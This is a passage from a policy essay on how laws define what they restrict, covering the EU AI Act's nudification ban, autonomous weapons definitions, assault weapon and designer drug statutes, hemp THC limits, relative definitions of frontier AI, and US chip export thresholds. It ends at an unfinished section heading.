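In 2026 the EU legislature wrote a similar test into the law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no new bans. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the ban came from the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament, which proposed an equivalent ban at the same time. Both were responding to "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic naked one. The amendment was signed on 8 July, according to Radel-Cormann (2026), *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

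The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes two ways a provider can break the new ban. The first is to offer a system intended to generate or alter intimate material without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The second is to offer a system for which producing this material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", even if unintended, without reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

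This partly solves the problem of general-purpose systems. A provider of an image generator cannot avoid the ban by showing that it advertised the product for greeting cards. The second branch prohibits releasing the capability without adequate protection, but the preamble states that providers may continue developing the technical capability to generate images.

The regulation covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, so cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside it. A clothing app may show someone's body with that person's explicit consent. Exposing more of the body in an existing intimate photograph counts as "manipulation", but brightening the photograph does not. The ban on child sexual abuse material allows authorised testers to check whether a system can produce such material.

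The safeguards are much harder to define. They can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and responding to reports of abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must allow for foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification". A developer cannot tell from these phrases how many failures are too many. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the February 2025 guidelines do not cover the new prohibitions. As of early December 2026, the ban is only days old, so courts have not had time to clarify it.

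Enforcement of the older bans was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor would share the work. Under the amended Act, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same company or group of companies built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A national authority would deal with an unrelated employer who misused that system. In the webcam example, one body could therefore investigate what the developer should have prevented, and another could investigate what the employer did.

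### How much a human decides

Article 5 does not cover autonomous weapons, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion also depends on purpose, so the Act applies to an identification system that a company sells to both an army and a police force.

The main proposals for autonomous weapons draw the line according to the human's role in an attack. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

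The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before fielding. It exempts some categories from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. All weapons with autonomous functions must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department lets the meaning of "appropriate" vary with the weapon and the situation.

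Governments have discussed an international definition in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human intervening in those tasks. Its core is close to the American definition. Both would cover a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds, but not one that waits for a soldier to choose each tank.

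The two texts differ more in detail and in consequences. The American directive explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator watches it and can stop it, while the Geneva draft leaves more room to argue that a watching operator has "intervened". But the draft would have supported international limits, prohibiting weapons that armed forces cannot use lawfully and restricting the others. The directive is an internal policy, which the department can revise without asking Congress or another country.

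Neither definition specifies how much a human must contribute for the decision to count as human. An officer might receive a list of 200 targets from a computer and have ten seconds to approve each. Formally, the officer has selected every target, but in practice he or she may be doing little more than pressing a button. An inspector could not discover this by taking the weapon apart, and would need to know how much time the officer had, what information was on the screen and how often officers reject a suggestion. An army could also remove the approval step with a software update, which would turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any visible change.

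The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider a possible basis for a future instrument, as Travers (2026) described it in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*. By the midpoint of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. They did not get a mandate to negotiate one. The convention decides by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

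Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The American and Geneva definitions are similar, which suggests that the wording of the definition was not the main obstacle, and that governments may refuse to let a treaty restrict autonomous weapons even when they broadly agree on what counts as one.

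### The case for and against lines drawn by purpose

The best argument for defining a class by purpose is that it can leave useful applications alone. A numerical limit on how accurately software recognises emotions would treat a call centre's staff monitor and an aid for autistic people alike, whereas Article 5 can ban the first and allow the second. A ban defined by purpose also needs no update when a smaller or differently designed model gains the same ability. Legislators still have to notice new harms, and nudification apps were already in wide use when the EU added them to the list of bans. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) notes that the Commission must review the list every year.

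Purpose-based bans also tend to take effect late. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a company may build and study a manipulative system in its laboratory. This delay is reasonable for emotion recognition, because a regulator can stop the practice after the first complaint and still prevent most of the harm. It would work poorly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one successful misuse might kill many people before any regulator could examine the user's purpose. The AI Act addresses such dangers outside Article 5, by placing duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models regardless of intended use.

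The need to prove intent is mainly a problem for bans that cover only a system's intended purpose. Under the "objective or effect" wording and the 2026 safeguard test, a regulator can act without evidence of what the provider wanted, but has to show that the system is likely to distort behaviour, or that it reproducibly produces the prohibited images and that better safeguards were available. This is fairly practical for images, since an inspector can enter a series of prompts and count the results. Showing that a chatbot has impaired someone's ability to make decisions is much harder, so the same statutory wording could work better against some kinds of AI system than others.

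## Using lists and covering near-copies: assault weapons and designer drugs

A legislature can avoid arguments about how a product works or what it is for by naming the products it restricts, since anyone can check a name against a list. But a list covers only what its drafters knew about, so a manufacturer can alter a listed product slightly and sell the result as something new. American legislators tried several kinds of wording to deal with this problem for both guns and drugs.

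### The 1994 federal ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of "semiautomatic assault weapons" for ten years. These guns fired like any other semi-automatic, so Congress could not define them by their firing mechanism, as it had done with machine guns, and used names and features instead. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study for the US Department of Justice, reports that the statute named 18 models and variations, including the AR-15, the Uzi and the TEC-9 pistol, and also covered shotguns with revolving cylinders.

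A features test covered other guns. The ban included semi-automatic rifles that accepted a detachable ammunition magazine and had at least two of these features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash hider (or a barrel threaded for one), and a grenade launcher. Pistols and shotguns had their own feature lists. ATF eventually identified 118 variations that met the definition. To win votes, legislators added an appendix exempting several hundred hunting and sporting guns by name.

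Manufacturers only had to remove enough features to comply with the ban. Colt sold the Match Target, essentially an AR-15 without the flash hider, threaded barrel and bayonet mount. It kept the pistol grip, since the test allowed one feature. Intratec took the threaded barrel and barrel shroud off the TEC-9 and called the new pistol the AB-10, for "after ban". It was otherwise identical and accepted the same 32-round magazines. A draft of the bill covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns, which might have stopped this, but legislators dropped the phrase during negotiations. Officials applied the remaining ban on "copies or duplicates" mainly to exact copies.

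Opponents called the listed features largely cosmetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. Supporters replied that a pistol grip, for example, helps a shooter control a rifle during rapid fire. Koper and colleagues thought the magazine was arguably the most important feature of most of these guns, because a large one lets a shooter fire many rounds without reloading. The 1994 law separately banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds. This numerical limit affected far more guns than the list did, and manufacturers could not avoid it by removing a listed feature such as a bayonet mount.

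### The effect on crime

Koper's team first studied the ban's effects up to 1996 and later extended the work to 2003. They checked whether the banned guns had become scarcer, then whether criminals used them less, and then whether fewer people were shot. They compared the prices of banned models with those of similar legal ones, using a standard guide to gun values. To measure criminal use, they relied mainly on guns recovered by police, nationally and in six cities.

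Assault weapon prices rose by more than 50 percent during 1994 as dealers and collectors anticipated the ban. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice their usual number of these weapons before the ban took effect. By early 1996, this stock and the legal substitutes had brought prices almost back to where they started.

The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17 to 72 percent, depending on the city. Most of the decline came from pistols. Koper and colleagues found no clear decline for assault rifles, though crimes with them were too rare to measure well and the legal versions complicated the count. Criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s. The researchers could not credit the ban with any of the decade's fall in gun violence. They expected the effects of renewing it to be "small at best and perhaps too small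 for reliable measurement".

Near-copies explain only part of this. Before the ban, most studies found assault weapons in about 2 percent of gun crimes, and none found them in more than 8 percent, while guns with large magazines accounted for 14 to 26 percent. Even a list of assault weapons that no manufacturer could evade would therefore have had little effect on total gun crime. The law also exempted existing stock of roughly 1.5 million assault weapons and 25 million large magazines, and importers added another 4.7 million old magazines by 2000. The study is better evidence about drafting than about gun control in general. It shows how quickly manufacturers can supply a legal substitute when the listed features matter little to performance. Congress let the ban expire in September 2004.

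### California's redefinitions

California started earlier and kept trying for longer. In January 1989 a man with an AK-47-type rifle killed five children at a school in Stockton, and the state banned about 40 models by name that year. According to the Assembly Committee on Public Safety's *SB 880* (2016), an analysis of a later bill, manufacturers then sold "copycat" guns that differed from the listed ones in some trivial way, perhaps only in name. The attorney general could ask a court to extend the list, but only to identical weapons.

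In 1999 the legislature added a features test that was stricter than the federal one. A single listed feature was enough to ban a rifle that could take a detachable magazine. Under state regulations, a magazine was detachable if a person could remove it without taking the gun apart or using a tool, and a bullet counted as a tool. Manufacturers then introduced the "bullet button", a magazine release that the shooter presses with the tip of a bullet. Changing magazines still took only seconds, but legally the magazine was no longer detachable. By 2012 several leading companies were advertising "California compliant" rifles.

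The 2016 bill, which became law, required a rifle with any of the listed features to have a fixed magazine, one that nobody can remove without disassembling the firing action. Rifles with a detachable magazine and none of the features remained legal. The committee's analysis notes that in 2011 a man killed 69 people at a Norwegian youth camp with such a rifle, which was legal in California. According to Giffords' *Assault Weapons in California*, the state's current definition also covers guns that are "not technically a rifle, pistol, or shotgun", which earlier definitions missed because they named only those three types.

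California took ten years to respond to the copycats and another seventeen to deal with detachable magazines properly. On 2 December 2026, the US Supreme Court heard argument on whether the Constitution allows states to ban such guns at all, and it seemed closely divided, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*.

### Drugs "substantially similar" to listed drugs

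The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, mostly by name, with the strictest controls on schedule I. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a drug, but the ordinary procedure is slow, and even an emergency order usually comes after people have started selling the drug. By the early 1980s, underground chemists were making "designer drugs", versions of listed drugs altered just enough to fall outside the schedules.

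Congress responded in 1986 with the Analogue Act, which contains the kind of similarity clause that the gun legislators later dropped. If a substance is intended for human consumption, the Act treats it as a schedule I drug when it is an "analogue" of a drug in schedule I or II. The definition has three parts:

- The substance's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug.
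- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of a listed drug.
- The seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.

Because an "or" comes before the last part of the definition, a literal reader might think that meeting any one part was enough. Most courts have required both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended. Without the structural requirement, concentrated caffeine might count as an analogue of an illegal stimulant, as a federal court in Colorado pointed out in *United States v. Forbes* (1992).

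"Substantially similar" has no settled meaning in chemistry. Molecules with similar structures can behave very differently in the body. Software can score structural similarity, but chemists have never agreed on what score counts as substantial. In *Forbes*, experts disagreed about whether a drug called AET resembled two listed hallucinogens, and the judge held that the Act was too vague to apply to it. Other courts have generally upheld the Act and let juries choose between the experts. A seller may therefore learn only at trial whether a substance was an analogue, and a later jury can decide differently about the same substance.

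### What a seller has to know

Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", recreational drugs with effects like those of cocaine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up" and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. But he often labelled them "not for human consumption", or stated that a product contained no listed drugs or analogues of them, using language he had taken from the Analogue Act. The judge told the jury, in effect, that it could convict him if he knew he was distributing a substance with effects similar to those of a listed drug and intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on nine counts.

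In *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court found this instruction incomplete. Justice Thomas wrote that the government must prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It can do this by showing either that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had made a difference.

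Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. In a "pop quiz", he asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. People use both recreationally, but only hydrocodone is controlled, and many readers would have to guess.

McFadden had also argued that the Act would be too vague unless the court adopted his stricter test. Thomas answered that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness, and for some defendants it clearly does. A shop assistant who believes the packet contains a bath product is not guilty. But the requirement helps a careful chemist much less. A chemist who knows a new compound's exact structure and effects has all the knowledge the government would need to prove, yet still cannot be sure whether a jury would find the compound "substantially similar" to a listed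 drug.

### Controlling a whole class, or an effect

Legislators can avoid this uncertainty by describing a family of substances precisely. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in schedule I. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025. The definition lists kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covers any new substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of them. A chemist can check this from the substance's structure, without judging similarity or testing the drug's effects.

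The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the temporary order in 2021 and found that police encounters with the newly covered substances had dropped sharply. China's own class-wide control, imposed in May 2019, may account for part of the drop. Annual US overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids still rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to more than 70,000 in 2021. Most involved fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell without authorisation, so those figures are weak evidence of whether the class was well drawn.

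The class includes thousands of possible compounds, most of which nobody has tested. Critics objected that some may be harmless or even medically useful, and cited one that appeared to block opioids as the overdose antidote naloxone does. The definition also misses dangerous drugs from other families. Nitazenes, a chemically unrelated group of opioids, spread after 2019, and the DEA went back to scheduling compounds individually to cover them.

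The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines drugs by their effect rather than their chemical structure. It prohibits producing or supplying any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless an exemption applies. A drug designer cannot escape the ban by altering a molecule, because the new drug must still be psychoactive to sell. But the definition also covers coffee, wine and cigarettes, so Parliament had to list exemptions for caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, medicines and ordinary food.

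A Home Office review in 2018 found that the law had largely ended open sales in shops. In the official crime survey, the share of adults in England and Wales who reported using these drugs in the previous year fell from 0.7 percent just before the Act to 0.4 percent just after it. Street dealers took over much of the remaining trade, and use persisted among homeless people and prisoners. Two prosecutions over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed in 2017 because the gas is also a medicine and seemed to be exempt. The Court of Appeal later rejected that defence for recreational sales, and in 2023 the government added nitrous oxide, by name, to its older list of controlled drugs.

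### Hemp and the wrong measurement

A precise definition can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Hemp and marijuana are the same species. In 2018 Congress legalised hemp, defining it as cannabis with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 is the main intoxicating form of THC, but there are others. The Congressional Research Service's *Change to Federal Definition of Hemp and Implications for Federal Enforcement* (2025) describes how sellers took the law to permit products with little delta-9 but plenty of another intoxicating form. Sweets and drinks containing delta-8 THC spread across the country, some in packets resembling those of well-known snacks.

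The limit's second weakness was that it measured concentration, not dose. A five-gram gummy could contain 15 milligrams of delta-9 THC, which could be intoxicating, and still pass a properly conducted laboratory test. It met the 0.3 percent limit because the sugar and gelatine counted towards its weight.

Congress rewrote the definition of hemp in November 2025, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026). The 0.3 percent limit now applies to total THC, including THCA, a compound that turns into THC when smoked. Each container of a finished product may hold no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and other cannabinoids (the plant's family of active compounds) with similar effects. The definition also excludes products with cannabinoids that the plant cannot make, or that it can make but that were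 manufactured outside it. The new text thus combines two numerical limits with a similarity clause and a test of how the product was made.

Only one of these changes took effect on 12 November 2026, the original date for all of them. Since then, federal law has banned hemp products containing cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce naturally (Angell, 2026, *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*). On 2 September, President Trump had signed a delay that moved most of the other restrictions to 11 December (Hasse, 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). As of early December, the total-THC limit and the container limit are therefore not yet in force. Most delta-8 products also have until 11 December, because the plant naturally makes small amounts of delta-8.

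The container limit may be too broad. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, calculates that a five-milligram gummy contains nearly 13 times the limit, but notes that the limit could also cover some non-intoxicating CBD oils with only traces of THC. The US Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, told Reed that the new rules would eliminate 95 percent of hemp-derived cannabinoid products. That estimate comes from a lobby, but it gives some idea of how much more the new rules prohibit. A bill introduced on 17 November would raise the concentration limit to 1 percent and add a minimum age of 21 and compulsory testing.

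Congress also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 90 days to publish lists of the cannabinoids that the plant can produce and of those with effects similar to THC. The lists were due in February 2026, but the FDA had not published them by August. If they were still missing in November, sellers had to decide for themselves which cannabinoids the first phase of the ban covered.

### Relative definitions of frontier AI

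A law that listed AI models by name would go out of date even faster than a list of guns, because developers release new versions every few months and can easily rename a model. A clause covering similar models would help, but the Analogue Act's comparison of structures works poorly for AI. Separately trained models can have entirely different weights and very similar abilities, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards while leaving its weights almost unchanged. A drafter would therefore have to compare what the models can do.

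The 2024 draft of SB 1047 did this with a fixed reference point, the performance of models from that year. A relative definition has a moving reference point and covers whatever is close to the best models of its time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, defined frontier models at its launch as large-scale machine-learning models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can perform a wide variety of tasks. This reasonably described what the Forum wanted to study, but it would be far too narrow as a legal test. It would exclude a model that matched the leading one without beating it. It might even exclude the leading model after release, since that model would then be one of the "existing models" that a frontier model has to exceed.

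*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by covering any general-purpose AI that performs at a level "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". This definition includes close followers as well as the leader, and probably the best open-weight models too, since the gap Epoch AI found in cyber capabilities was well under a year. Nobody has to update a number when training methods improve, because the definition is relative to the best current systems.

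Suppose a model sets a new record in January 2026, a competitor beats it in June, and a regulator reviews the first model in February 2027. By then, thirteen months have passed since the best AI first reached that level, but only eight since another model surpassed it. A statute would have to specify which period counts and which tests measure performance, since a model can lead in mathematics but trail in biology.

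On either count, the model eventually leaves the class without having changed. This makes some sense for audits, the purpose Brundage and colleagues have in mind, because auditors are scarce and the newest systems are the least understood. It makes less sense for restricting dangerous abilities. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer because a competitor has released a better one. Defences may improve in the meantime, but a drafter should not assume they will improve on the same schedule.

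Some developers could easily tell in advance whether a relative definition covers them. A company training what it expects to be the world's best model can assume it is covered, and a university department several years behind can assume it is not. Companies near the one-year boundary would find it harder, because before training they have to predict both their own model's performance and what their competitors will release in the meantime. If the "state of the art" includes unreleased models, they may not even know what it is today.

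In this respect, a relative definition gives people less warning than the Analogue Act does. Thomas could say that a seller who knew the features of his drug knew all the facts that made selling it illegal. An AI developer could know everything about its own model and still not know how good someone else's is, a fact that determines its own model's legal status. A knowledge requirement like the one in *McFadden* might protect that developer from punishment but would not help it plan.

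A regulator could supply the missing fact by publishing reference models and their test scores, perhaps every three months. A new model's status would depend on the list in force when its training began, so developers would have to estimate only their own results. The law should also provide for late publication, given what happened with the FDA's lists. The simplest rule would keep the previous list in force until the regulator publishes a new one.

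## Setting a number for hardware: export controls on supercomputers and AI chips

A fixed number avoids the planning problem that relative definitions create. A chipmaker can calculate a new chip's speed while designing it and compare it with a published limit, without knowing what its competitors are about to release. It can also design a chip to fall just below the limit. The United States has used such numbers in export controls on supercomputers and, since 2022, on AI chips. Products above the limit need a licence for certain countries, and this requirement works like a ban when officials refuse nearly every application.

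### Supercomputers and MTOPS

In the 1990s the US government rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Exporters calculated the figure from a machine's specifications with an official formula, which gave full weight to calculations on 64-bit numbers and less to those on shorter numbers. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, and exporters needed a licence to send those countries a computer above the MTOPS limit. Sales to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were practically prohibited.

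The table shows the limits for countries such as China and Russia. Until 2000, buyers with military links faced a lower limit than civilian ones.

| Change announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 1,500, up from 195 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
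| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about eight years, with most of the increase towards the end. Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gives the usual reason, "rapid technological advances in computing capability". Ordinary machines kept reaching speeds that had recently belonged to supercomputers. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop with army tanks around it, because the machine was fast enough to need an export licence for some countries. The government justified the 2002 limit by pointing to servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS. Each processor therefore provided roughly 6,000 MTOPS, about three times what the 1996 rules had allowed for a whole computer sold to a military buyer in China.

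Buyers could also link several smaller computers into a cluster. In *Export Controls*, its review of the increases in 2000, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) objected that the government had considered only individual computers, even though clusters that other countries could buy already exceeded the new limits. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the State Department believed that clustering had made effective control impossible, while a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. Both could be right, since some problems divide easily among many computers and others require constant communication between them.

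The 2002 increase also shows how much a regulator can depend on the companies it regulates. An industry coalition had asked for the change in August 2001. Its representatives told defence officials that 32-processor servers would flood the market in early 2002, and the president's report to Congress listed ten companies as producers. When GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making such a server. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign availability. The law also required the president to examine the military uses of the newly released computers and their effect on national security, but GAO found little analysis of either.

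Officials and industry told the same auditors that MTOPS no longer reflected what modern computers could do. In 2006 the United States replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", a measure agreed with its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. The measure counts trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, then multiplies that rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The new limit also needed frequent updates, rising from 0.75 to 70 by the early 2020s.

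### The first AI chip limit

Adjusted peak performance measures 64-bit calculations, which suits weather forecasting and nuclear simulation because they need precise numbers. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but fewer than 20 trillion 64-bit ones. A limit based on 64-bit calculations would therefore leave out most of the computing power that makes the chip useful for AI.

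In October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced a limit designed for AI chips. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers involved. The department later named this product total processing performance, or TPP. For the A100 the sum is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The A100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, 624 trillion per second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

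The 2022 rule required a licence for chips sold to China if they had a score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect carries data between chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The A100 met both conditions, with an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, a version of the A100 for China. It kept the A100's computing speed, so its TPP was still 4,992, but its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met all its conditions, so the A800 needed no licence. Nvidia then made the same change to the much faster H100. The resulting H800 had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its interconnect also ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

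The slower interconnect made training less efficient but did not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department had concluded well before then that the redesigned chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, in its explanation of the 2023 update).

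### Performance density

The department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. But buyers could still get around a per-chip limit by buying more, smaller chips. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* gives this as the reason for a second measure, performance density. This is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes.

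The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Suppose Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would stay at 6.0, because the area shrinks along with the performance. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the strictest controls for data-centre chips that met either of these tests:

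- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more

The three small chips would meet the second test. Four even smaller ones, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would fall outside it, though a buyer would have to pay for and connect four times as many chips.

The rule also created a middle band for chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter could send these to China after notifying the government and waiting up to 25 days for an objection. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. This exemption covered most gaming hardware but not Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers the 4090 D, with fewer working cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

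The department also had to clarify how to calculate the score. Companies had complained that the 2022 text allowed several methods, and Bureau of Industry and Security officials agreed that its technical notes were inadequate. The same chip can fall above or below the limit depending on whether an engineer counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation or two.

### What the H20's memory left open

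Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The middle band started at 2,400 for a chip of the H20's density, so the H20 missed it by 32 points, or a little over 1 percent. Nvidia used a piece of silicon as large as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, and left much of its computing capacity switched off. This gave a density of about 2.9, also just below the 3.2 that would have put the H20 in the middle band under the band's other test. The density limit was meant to catch small, efficient chips, and Nvidia could stay under it by using more silicon than the permitted speed required.

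The table compares the chips. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect, GB per second | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 2022 limit | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Above | Above |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Below | Above |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Above | Above |
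| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Below | Above |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Below | Below |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance but about 20 percent more memory bandwidth. It also has the H100's full interconnect speed, which Nvidia could restore once the 2023 rule no longer used that speed as a criterion for restricting chips.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a language model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. The H100 can read them about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. When a chip serves one user and generates one token at a time, those figures are the most tokens it can produce per second, so the H20 is faster at this job despite having much less computing power. The H100 is faster when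 serving many users together, because each reading of the weights then supports more calculations, and it is far better for pretraining.

The gap mattered more as developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which both require a model to generate huge amounts of text. The Commerce Department had chosen a measure that fits pretraining and ended up allowing a chip that was good at text generation, which was a growing share of the work.

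In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to the company's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government thus restricted chips by their similarity to a named product, and it did so by letter rather than by changing the published thresholds. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the administration reversed the policy three months later. In August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

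### The H200 terms

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had blocked in April.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It left the 4,800 limit in place, so the H200 still needs a licence. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse such applications, but they now consider them case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth.

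The government seems to have set these limits to fit existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a technology vendor's analysis, puts AMD's MI325X at 1,300 × 16 = 20,800, 1 percent below the limit. AMD launched the chip in 2024, before the government set the limit, so it cannot have designed the chip to fit.

The January rule also makes it hard to design a new chip to fit the limit. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Unit sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its unit sales to American customers. This cap would have excluded a chip like the H20, which Nvidia made for China.

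Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China had its own import controls and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Each company had to keep most of its US-licensed chips outside mainland China, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter, but said in November that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). As of early December, the legal route exists, but Nvidia is not using it.

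### Counting the data centre

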